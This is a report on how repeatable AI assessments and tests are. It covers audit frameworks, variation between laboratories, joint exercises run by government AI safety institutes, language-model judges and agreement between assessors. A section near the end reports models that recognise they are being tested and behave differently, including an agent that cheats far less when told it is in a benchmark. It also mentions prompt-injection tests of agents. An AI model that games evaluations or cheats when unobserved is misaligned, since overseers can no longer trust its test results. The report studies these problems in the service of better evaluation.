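Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the links count relative to the seeds. The same network always produces the same scores, so the calculation is repeatable. But someone has to draw the links and choose the seeds first, and Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing seeds is subjective. The method seems to move the judgement to an earlier step, where readers are less likely to notice it.

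### A certification scheme

*AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a more demanding instrument that they are developing with the Swiss certification body CertX. They derived a list of objectives from an analysis of 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. Each objective comes with "means of compliance", which are processes that must be in place, documents that must exist, or technical methods that the applicant must apply.

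One objective is for the applicant to define metrics for the system's performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant chooses a suitable set of metrics for each main task, states the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. A certifier can easily verify that the documentation exists, but still has to judge whether the metrics are "suitable", and the objective sets no minimum performance.

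The applicant first rates its own system as minimal, limited or high risk. The certifier checks this rating, which determines how rigorous the evaluation will be. A base project in Jira, a task-tracking program, contains the objectives, and the certifier copies and adapts it for each client. The certifier then assesses the system against the means of compliance. Forster and colleagues also built software that reruns the technical tests whenever the system's code or data change.

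The adaptation makes the scheme more relevant to each client but makes certificates harder to compare. A buyer would need to know which objectives the certifier changed or removed.

Human oversight has 62 objectives, more than any other area, but only 65 means of compliance. Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, or about three per objective. The difference probably reflects how much harder oversight is to measure. Forster and colleagues report that oversight still lacks established methods and metrics. They began with reliability and transparency because those were easier to automate, and had not yet added fairness.

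They tried the workflow on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the scheme is effective and adaptable, but the paper does not report the findings for either system. The trials suggest that the software can run on quite different systems, but without a comparison between certifiers, there is no evidence on whether two certifiers would reach the same decision.

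### The Carnegie Mellon assurance framework

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed their four-part framework for outside assessors who examine both how a team built a system and what resulted.

To complete the responsibility matrix, the assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. The matrix has a cell for each role at each stage of the system's life, where the assessor records how much responsibility that role had. Kim and colleagues left the cells blank because the answers differ between systems.

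**Interview protocol.** Assessors ask everyone the same general questions, such as which tools they used to meet their responsibilities and what they would change. They also ask main questions for particular roles and stages, and optional ones if time permits. They may reword questions, especially for people without a technical background. On oversight, a main question for deployers is how they know when to roll the model back to an earlier version. Asking leaders what would make them shut the system down is optional, so an assessor who is short of time could skip it.

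The **maturity matrix** is the scoring guide. The assessor grades each of its 41 rows twice, once for process, using the interviews, and once for outcomes, using the data, code, models and documents. The grades are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The row closest to human oversight covers the response to harm. Its outcome grade is "basic" if a procedure for rolling back the model exists, even if it is untested, and "intermediate" if the team has tested the procedure, assigned roles and set up automated alerts.

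This is a good criterion because an assessor can ask for the test records. Other rows are vaguer. In the row on whether a system fits the organisation's way of working, the top two process grades differ mainly in whether there is "some room for improvement", and two reasonable assessors could easily disagree about that.

**Report template.** The report lists the people interviewed and the material reviewed, gives a rating for each stage and for the whole system, and recommends the steps needed to reach the next grade. There are four ratings:

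1. The assessor did not have enough access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but not best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The lowest grade in a stage determines that stage's rating, and the lowest stage rating determines the overall rating. A single "lagging" grade therefore limits the whole system to a 2. This prevents a strong result in one area from hiding a serious weakness in another, but it also means that one mistaken grade can keep a system from the top rating. Suppose a system deserves at least "intermediate" on all 82 grades, and an assessor mistakenly grades it below that 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the system has only a 19% chance (0.98⁸²) of receiving the 4 it deserves.

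#### The two trials

Kim and colleagues first tried the framework on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, interviewing four people who had worked on it. The firm had built the tool largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it.

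The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. The interviews covered seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to get it. The same person struggled with some of the interview questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. Staff turnover had also left gaps in what the interviewees knew, since three teams had worked on the model.

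These useful findings cover matters that a test of the model alone would miss. They also support the argument for assessing early, since asking in the first month who wanted the tagging tool might have saved the firm the cost of building it.

Kim and colleagues interviewed six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit organisation about the framework. After a short presentation, most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Three warned that assessors could make mistakes, for instance through inconsistent judgement. One repeatedly called the framework too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

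#### What the trials could not show

The trials barely tested half of the framework. The team collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so it lacked the material that the outcome grades are supposed to be based on. Under the framework's rules, both systems should apparently have received a 1 for inadequate access.

There are other reasons for caution. The team drew on the tagging interviews to design the maturity matrix and then applied the matrix to the same tool, so that trial was not an independent test. No second team graded either system. Nobody from an affected community took part, although the protocol has questions for them. Both trials covered work already done, and the team did not follow any organisation afterwards to see whether the recommendations helped. The experts judged the framework from a presentation, without using it, and the team found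 some of them through its own contacts. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped to fund the research.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their evidence exploratory. The interviews seem able to uncover real problems. It is still unknown whether the grades are repeatable or whether organisations improve by following the advice.

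### Fixed criteria or open inquiry?

The three instruments leave different decisions to the person using them:

| | ALTAI | Certification scheme | Carnegie Mellon framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The organisation itself | A certifier | An outside assessor |
| Evidence | Not specified | Processes, documents and technical tests | Interviews, data, code, models and documents |
| Scoring | Mostly yes or no | Against listed means of compliance | Four grades, with the lowest deciding |
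| Left to judgement | What would justify a "yes" | Whether metrics are suitable, and what to adapt for a client | Which optional questions to include, and where one grade ends and the next begins |

Fixed criteria make results easier to compare. If every assessor enters the same 200 overrides, a hospital can compare one triage tool's result with another's. The developer also knows in advance what it has to achieve.

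But a fixed list can only include problems that people thought of when they wrote it. The cardiac arrest tool in Copenhagen would probably have passed an override criterion, since dispatchers were free to ignore its alerts. Checking that criterion would not have led anyone to ask why the alerts did not help the dispatchers.

Fixed lists can also lead to box-ticking. An organisation that knows the criteria can produce the required documents without changing how it works, and Kim and colleagues worry that some will do this. The risk is probably greatest where the evidence is mostly documents, as it is for oversight. A criterion that requires a working demonstration is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

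In an open inquiry, assessors can follow up on an unexpected answer, as the Z-Inspection panels do, but the findings vary with the panel. This makes open inquiry better suited to advising a system's owner than to comparing 50 products for a regulator.

### Combining a fixed core with an open part

Several designs try to combine open questioning with fixed grading. In the Carnegie Mellon framework, the interviews are fairly open, but the assessor must record the results as fixed grades. The interviews can therefore reveal an unexpected problem, but it affects the rating only if it fits one of the 41 rows.

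Raza and colleagues assess every system on the same eight dimensions and let assessors add tests for a particular use. For an AI agent that provides personal care, an added test might check whether it hands over to a person when the user is in distress. If no test in a dimension suits a type of system, the assessor records "not applicable" instead of a zero, which avoids ALTAI's problem of irrelevant questions. The drawback is that two systems' oversight scores may come from different tests, so a reader should compare the results of the shared tests as well as the scores. The framework has not yet been validated in real deployments.

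The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives developers, deployers and auditors fixed headings for describing how people oversee a system, with examples of points to consider. Its users can then judge whether the arrangements are coherent, effective and feasible. The headings should make it harder to overlook a topic, but without a scoring rule they will not ensure that different users reach the same judgement. More of the core criteria may eventually come from a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, which according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is meant to put the EU AI Act's articles on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice.

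An open part is most useful if its findings later become part of the core. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they used the problems from their first interviews to design the matrix. The Copenhagen puzzle could likewise lead to a core criterion that users perform measurably better with a tool than without it.

However, each revision makes new results harder to compare with old ones. In the certification scheme, the means of compliance for transparency fell from 100 to 53 between versions, while the number of objectives stayed at 29. An owner who wants to know whether a system has improved since its last assessment should ask the assessor to apply both the old and the new criteria.

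## Technical tests and how far their results vary

Assessors can settle some criteria, such as the override criterion for the emergency department's ranking tool, only with a technical test. They run the system on a set of cases, record what it does and score the results. Another laboratory can repeat such a test much more exactly than a new panel can repeat a discussion, but it may still get a different score even if neither laboratory has made a mistake.

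### Five sources of variation

Suppose a laboratory tests a triage chatbot on written patient cases. The score depends on five things besides the chatbot's quality:

- The sample of cases: the laboratory can try only a tiny part of what patients might write, and another sample would contain more or fewer hard cases.
- Random output: a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how much.
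- Prompts and settings: the score can change with the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples and the maximum length of an answer.
- Software and tools: two providers may run the same model in differently compressed forms, and an AI agent may have a web browser in one laboratory and not in another.
- The scorer: a simple program, a person and a second language model may grade the same answer differently.

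Laboratories often set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, but answers still vary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists the way providers batch requests together as one cause.

Metrologists divide the variation in a measurement into two parts:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

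Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. Repeatability variance is the spread when one laboratory repeats the same test unchanged. In an AI test, it comes mostly from randomness in the model's output, and in the scorer's output if the scorer is a language model. Between-laboratory variance is the spread that would remain if every laboratory averaged many runs of its own test. It comes from choices each laboratory makes for itself, such as the prompt, the software and the scoring rules. Reproducibility variance is the sum of the two, and is the relevant measure for a buyer who compares one result from each of two laboratories.

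The larger source of variation accounts for most of the total. If the between-laboratory standard deviation is 3 points and the repeatability standard deviation is 1 point, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points. Removing all the randomness from the model would only reduce it to 3 points.

Random differences between samples of test cases add to a laboratory's repeatability variance if the laboratory draws new cases for every run. If it draws 200 cases once and reuses them, these differences add to the between-laboratory variance. The laboratory could then get almost identical scores every time, even though the scores depended heavily on which 200 cases it drew.

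### A system that should pass

Suppose a system would pass 90% of all the cases it could meet, and the criterion requires it to pass at least 88% of a random sample of 200, which is 176 cases. The system is good enough, so a perfect test would always pass it. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score across different samples, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

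About 95% of samples will give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here between 85.8% and 94.2%. The 88% threshold is well inside that range. The system has about a 14.5% chance of passing 175 cases or fewer and so failing the test.

If two laboratories test the same system, each drawing its own 200 cases and following the procedure perfectly, there is about a one in four chance (2 × 0.145 × 0.855) that one will pass the system and the other will fail it.

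More cases would help, although the standard error only halves when the number of cases quadruples:

| Cases per laboratory | Standard error | Chance that one laboratory fails the system | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | 14.5% | 25% |
| 800 | 1.1 points | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 0.2% | 0.3% |

These gains depend on the system being two points better than the threshold. If its true pass rate were exactly at the 88% threshold, the laboratories would disagree about half the time however many cases they used. A third verdict, "inconclusive", would be more honest when the 95% interval around the score includes the threshold. A laboratory that saw 180 passes in 200 cases would have to give that verdict.

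The laboratories could also share one set of 200 cases. They would then always agree, provided that the system always gives the same answer to the same case and the laboratories run and score it in the same way. But their verdict would be no more likely to be right, because there would still be a 14.5% chance that the shared sample is unlucky and both laboratories wrongly fail the system.

Two laboratories that use the same test cases can still disagree if the system answers partly at random. Suppose the system always passes 160 of the 200 cases and passes each of the other 40 half the time, so that it still averages 90%. If each laboratory ran every case once, they would reach opposite verdicts about one time in seven. Running every case several times and averaging the results would make this less likely. But if the 200 cases were a random sample from a larger population with the same mix,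 the average would still have a standard error of 1.4 points as an estimate for that population, however many times the laboratories repeated the cases. Reducing that error would require testing new cases.

### Three joint exercises

These calculations assume that the laboratories use the same methods, but real laboratories often don't. The best evidence on this comes from a network of government institutes that formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It now uses the longer name on the guide. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They have run three joint exercises to find out why test results differ.

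In the November 2024 exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) concluded that "small methodological differences can have a large impact". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five points. The institutes compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long they let the model reason before cutting it off. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

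If the other two scores did not change, the corrections reduced the standard deviation of the three results from 3.4 points to 0.9. Three laboratories are too few for a precise estimate, but the reduction suggests that nearly all the original variation was between laboratories. The British and American institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points with their scores. A reader could not have detected a 6-point error in the software from those margins, and a larger sample would not have revealed it either.

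The institutes could not resolve their differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, by fixing a bug. They had chosen different prompts on purpose, to see how much this mattered. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
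| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

All of these scores are valid. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British one is closer to what a user might get from a plain request. If a criterion required only "an F1 score of 80", whether the model passed would depend on who wrote the prompt.

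In the second exercise, in February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with questions on privacy, crime and intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. Singapore and Japan led this part, and Singapore ran the tests. A language model graded the answers, and people from each institute then checked the grades in the languages they knew. The British institute led a second part, on cybersecurity, in which the institutes agreed on the prompts beforehand and used the same software, Inspect. This saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

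The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents that use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and had two parts (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two other models, identified only as E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode.

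In the hacking tests, each agent attempted every puzzle ten times under the same settings, and its results varied between attempts. Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving each on some attempts and failing it on others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. A laboratory that ran each puzzle once would therefore get a rather different list of solved puzzles the next time, even if the total was similar. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and fell little further over the next five.

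With results this random, the scoring rule matters a great deal. One common rule, pass@10, counts a case as passed if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can break into a network, but it would be a bad rule for testing safety. An agent with a 90% chance of behaving safely on each attempt is almost certain to pass, but has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of behaving safely all ten times.

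The institutes then changed one setting at a time, and most of the changes mattered less than the first exercise might suggest. Rewording the agents' instructions or taking away one of their tools had no significant effect. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had reached the lower limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Higher temperatures made Model E less successful and had little effect on Model F. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British institute, has the two models the other way round, but the full report's analysis names Model E.)

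A length limit caused part of a large gap in 2024 but hardly mattered in 2025. It seems hard to predict which settings will affect a new model on a new test. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few representative tasks before running the full test. This takes few resources and would probably have revealed the problem with GSM8K.

### Language models as scorers

A simple program can check whether a mathematical answer is 42, but not whether a paragraph of medical advice is safe. People can judge the advice, but they are slow and expensive. Many laboratories therefore use another language model, called a judge, to grade the answers against written instructions.

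In the February 2025 exercise, the automated judge's scores looked fairly similar across languages, but people who checked them found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A reader who saw only the automated scores could have concluded that the models' safeguards worked about equally well in every language.

In the July exercise, two judge models and human annotators graded the same agent runs, with 156 tasks per language for each agent. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of the tasks (about 23% on average) and the other on 23% to 41% (about 28%). Most of these errors would not cancel out in an overall pass rate, because the judges were more lenient than the humans in most languages, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

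Seah and colleagues describe several kinds of error by the judges. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, the agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed the agent because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. One judge recorded that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an "outright refusal".

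Better instructions might prevent some of these errors. The original instructions described only the ways an agent could fail, and the team later added definitions of a pass. The judge originally also had to work out whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew. The French institute tried removing that step, which would prevent the mistake about the stolen accounts.

Unlike the error from a small sample, the error from a lenient judge does not shrink as cases are added. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 86%, below the threshold of 88%, and the judge wrongly passes a quarter of the failures but makes no other mistakes. The expected score is 86 + 14 × 0.25, or 89.5%. Adding thousands of cases would only make the laboratory more confident in the wrong verdict, and a second laboratory using the same judge would reach the same verdict.

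The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a judge against human grades on a representative sample. One technique it suggests is prediction-powered inference, which uses the human grades to correct the judge's score. In its simplest form, people grade a random sample of the answers, and the laboratory calculates how much higher the judge's pass rate was than the human graders' on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's score on the whole test. In the example, people might grade 200 answers and find that the judge had passed seven too many. The correction would be 3.5 points, which brings the score back to 86%. The correction would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the corrected score would still be too uncertain for a firm verdict. The method also depends on the human grades being right, and in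 the July exercise the annotators sometimes disagreed with one another.

### The 2026 guidance

The network put many of these lessons into its guide, dated 24 July 2026 in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The guide distinguishes between how a laboratory obtains answers and how it scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every system in a comparison. Prompts and settings should be the same if the aim is to compare how models respond to a given prompt, but may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. By this rule, the American and British institutes could both defend their SQuAD2.0 prompts, as long as they stated which aim they had.

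The guide asks evaluators to run each case several times and report the uncertainty. They should also keep the full logs, including the judge's, and record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and test code version. These records would let another laboratory find out why results differ, as the three institutes did with GSM8K. Evaluators also need them to repeat a test after an update.

The guide recommends choosing the number of cases with a power analysis, which estimates how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. For the system with a true rate of 90%, a laboratory would need about 1,550 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 88%, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. That is nearly eight times the 200 cases in the example. Writing and checking so many realistic cases would be expensive for many kinds of system, so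 a sector might do better to choose a threshold that good systems exceed by a wide margin.

This recommendation may conflict with another, that evaluators should not adjust their prompts on the cases they use for the final score, because the prompts might then suit only those cases. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the cases for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score, which would leave 40 to 60 of 200 cases for the score. With 50 cases, the standard error for a 90% pass rate is 4.2 points, twice as large as with 200. The guide calls this split a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of cases matters more. A laboratory with few cases might be better off fixing its prompt in advance and using nearly all of them for the score.

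The guide covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, which is a narrower scope than an assessor of trustworthiness would want. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, deliberate attempts to break its safeguards, and studies of whether it helps its users. It also excludes tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply to them. An assessor can use its advice on sampling and records for a safety test, but will need other guidance on how to design one.

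### Repeatable results that mislead

Even if laboratories removed most of the variation in their results, their tests could still be invalid. For example, test questions can leak into a developer's training data, and the model may then learn the answers without learning how to solve similar problems. Suppose a model passes 80% of new cases, but half of the test was in its training data and it passes every case in that half. It will score about 90% in every laboratory that uses the test.

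Keeping the questions private reduces this risk but makes the test harder for outsiders to check. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold some sensitive data, partly to prevent leaks. Several laboratories could also share a private set of cases to check one another's results. The set would lose its value if a laboratory leaked it or a model's provider kept the questions.

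Unrealistic conditions are another cause. In the July exercise, the agents used simulated tools, including a search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub that did not accept some of the site's usual commands. Agents often typed those commands anyway, so the test partly measured how they coped with a faulty copy. In the hacking tests, the agents met faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Every laboratory that used the same environment would get the same misleading results.

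Poor simulation can also make an agent look safer than it is. Some tasks hid a malicious instruction in a web page or a social media profile to see whether the agent would obey it. Sometimes the agent copied the instruction as text instead of obeying it. The agent would have passed the test, but a real attacker might have written a more convincing instruction.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave differently. Seah and colleagues saw signs of this in July 2025. In English, one agent showed awareness of a simulation in at least two runs and the other in at least five. One agent created a false identity as requested and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is hard to tell from this answer whether the agent would have done the same for a real fraudster.

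Models now recognise that they are being tested much more often than they did then. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost never doing so to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. That figure does not measure how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often it acted differently as a result.

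Another figure for the same model comes closer to measuring the effect of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic that used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts, these tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how to adjust the test results.

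*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tests Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a laboratory whose materials revealed to the model that it was being tested would greatly underestimate how often this model cheats.

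Models that recognise a test don't always look better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for greatly improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

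This may explain why peralice's added line worked. The line told the model that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which strongly hinted at the purpose. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks. Assessors can't allow for recognition by subtracting a few points from every safety score, because the error can go either way.

Assessors can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and under the network's guide they should report any they find. A model that writes no such remarks may still have recognised the test. This check may also become less useful, because UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

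A laboratory could instead run each case with and without an added line about the test, as peralice did, and publish both scores. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because a model that had already recognised the test would be unlikely to change its behaviour when told. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this problem, but they work for the company that runs the models and could study how people use them. An outside laboratory would have to ask the system owner for usage records.

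## Whether different assessors reach the same findings

Technical tests settle only some of the criteria in an assessment. For the others, assessors read documents, inspect records and interview people, and two assessors may read the same document and reach opposite findings. Several statistics can measure how often this happens, and their results can differ greatly.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors judge a system against the same 100 criteria:

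| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor fails | 10 | 10 |

Their raw agreement is 80%. But each of them passes 80 of the 100 criteria, so they would often agree even if they gave out their passes at random. Both would then pass 64% of the criteria (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which makes an expected agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

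kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure reflects a real problem for the system owner, who would receive a list of 20 failures from each assessor, with only 10 appearing on both lists.

Many assessments use grades instead of pass and fail. Ordinary kappa counts a gap of one grade the same as a gap of three, whereas weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. With linear weights, a gap of two grades counts twice as much as a gap of one, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. Krippendorff's alpha can also penalise larger gaps more, and it works for any number of assessors, even if some skip items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

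All these statistics can fall sharply when nearly everything passes. Suppose the two assessors both pass 90 criteria and each fail a different five of the other 10. Raw agreement is 90%, but expected agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89 for the same findings.

This happened in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), where five reviewers checked an Icelandic AI service's answers about the EU. Reviewers of the same answer agreed 74% of the time on whether it was free of invented content, yet Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several raters, was negative. The team reasonably relied on AC1 instead, but AC1 can also make assessors look more reliable than they are. In the example with 90% agreement, the assessors never agreed on a failure,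 so nobody knows whether they can recognise one. It is safer to publish the full table of counts with any statistic.

### Assessors with the same evidence

Few studies have given several assessors the same evidence about an AI system and compared the results. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored the security of KServe and vLLM, both open-source programs for running AI models. Each assessor scored 15 controls per project from 0 (missing) to 3 (strongest), using a written rubric and a fixed list of files. They gave the same score in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and were within one level in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights.

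The 96.7% agreement within one level is less impressive than it sounds, because two assessors who gave out these same scores at random would reach about 68%. Thirty cases is also a very small sample, so the rough 95% interval for the unweighted kappa is wide, from 0.15 to 0.67.

The assessors mostly disagreed where a project's documentation described a practice but no file showed that anything enforced it. The widest gap was over vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues don't think the assessors read the rubric in systematically different ways, but the published scores leave some doubt. The second assessor scored both projects one level higher than the first on incident response, and one level lower on publishing checksums, which let users verify that nobody has altered a release. Carelessness is less likely than a different reading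 of the rubric to produce the same difference in both projects.

They also expect such small gaps to have little effect on the final results. But seven of the twelve disagreements were between 0 and a higher score. The framework puts an attack in the most feasible category if any core safeguard against it has a strength of 0, so a gap of one level can change the results considerably.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) studied legal judgement on a larger scale. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Three legal experts from a team of six (students, graduates and qualified lawyers) then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how likely the system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act. Agreement between the experts, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which the researchers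 consider too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one strict and one lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. Marino and colleagues rightly kept their scores, because a company can't remove a strict assessor after seeing the verdict. In the worst case, three experts read the same account of how a credit-scoring system manages risk and scored it 1, 5 and 5.

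The third study, *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), evaluates TERE4AI, a tool that reads a project's documentation and writes requirements for it from the AI Act. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of these requirements, written for a hiring tool and a medical imaging tool, on correctness, completeness, clarity and specificity to the system. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement passed 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the question, but alpha ranged from −0.13 to 0.16.

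At least 95% of the scores on each question were favourable, so there was little variation for the experts to agree about. One expert also gave every requirement a 5 for correctness, while another gave most a 4. Comparing these alphas with the 0.651 doesn't show that lawyers agree more than ethicists do, because Marino and colleagues deliberately varied how compliant their documents were.

Two further details suggest the experts were less united than the 91% to 93% implies. All five placed the hiring tool in the Act's high-risk category, but for the imaging tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The owner would care far more about this disagreement than about the clarity of a requirement, since a prohibited system can't be sold. A sixth expert gave low clarity scores to 9 of 17 requirements, while none of the other five did so for more than one. Siqueira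 de Cerqueira and colleagues excluded this expert from the main figures for rating only one system, using a rule they set after the ratings came back. Including the sixth expert would not have changed any majority.

This is very little evidence. The main figures in the three studies come from 13 assessors, the largest study used invented systems, and experts in the third judged requirements rather than whether a system met them. No study had two teams fully assess the same system. The assessors in each study received the same evidence, whereas in practice they would choose whom to interview and which records to request. Findings would therefore probably differ more in full assessments than they did in these studies.

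### Lessons from grading medical studies

Medical researchers do a similar task when they grade the quality of published studies against a checklist. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score*, nine raters graded 33 papers on radiomics, which extracts measurements from medical images. Agreement between raters was poor to moderate, with an intraclass correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.30 and 0.55. But when experienced raters graded the same papers again a month later, they closely matched their own earlier scores, with an intraclass correlation between 0.91 and 0.99.

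These scores were repeatable but not very reproducible. A certification body that checks consistency by having assessors redo their own cases could get a reassuring result and still learn almost nothing about whether different assessors would agree.

Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, tested whether training improves agreement between raters. Six raters used PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether a study gives a distorted picture of how well a prediction model performs. They graded 20 studies with only the published instructions, and their agreement on the overall rating was barely better than chance (AC1 of 0.071). They then went through every item together, spent two four-hour meetings on their disagreements and received a manual of decision rules for melanoma studies. On 22 further studies, AC1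 for the overall rating rose by 0.405, to about 0.48.

The improvement was uneven. Two of the checklist's four areas hardly changed, and the one on statistical analysis reached only 0.294. There was no untrained group for comparison, so practice may also explain part of the gain.

*Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)* did have such a group and found much less benefit. The intraclass correlation was 0.433 among raters who attended a preliminary training session and 0.393 among those who did not, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Kaiser's raters had worked through their own disagreements and had a manual, which may explain their larger gain, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

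### Ways to improve agreement

Training on shared cases therefore looks worthwhile if it includes real disagreements and ends in written rules. However, Kaiser and colleagues warn that assessors who train together may learn to agree only with one another. Another group could agree equally well on a different standard. For findings to be comparable across assessment bodies, assessors from all of them would need to train on the same cases.

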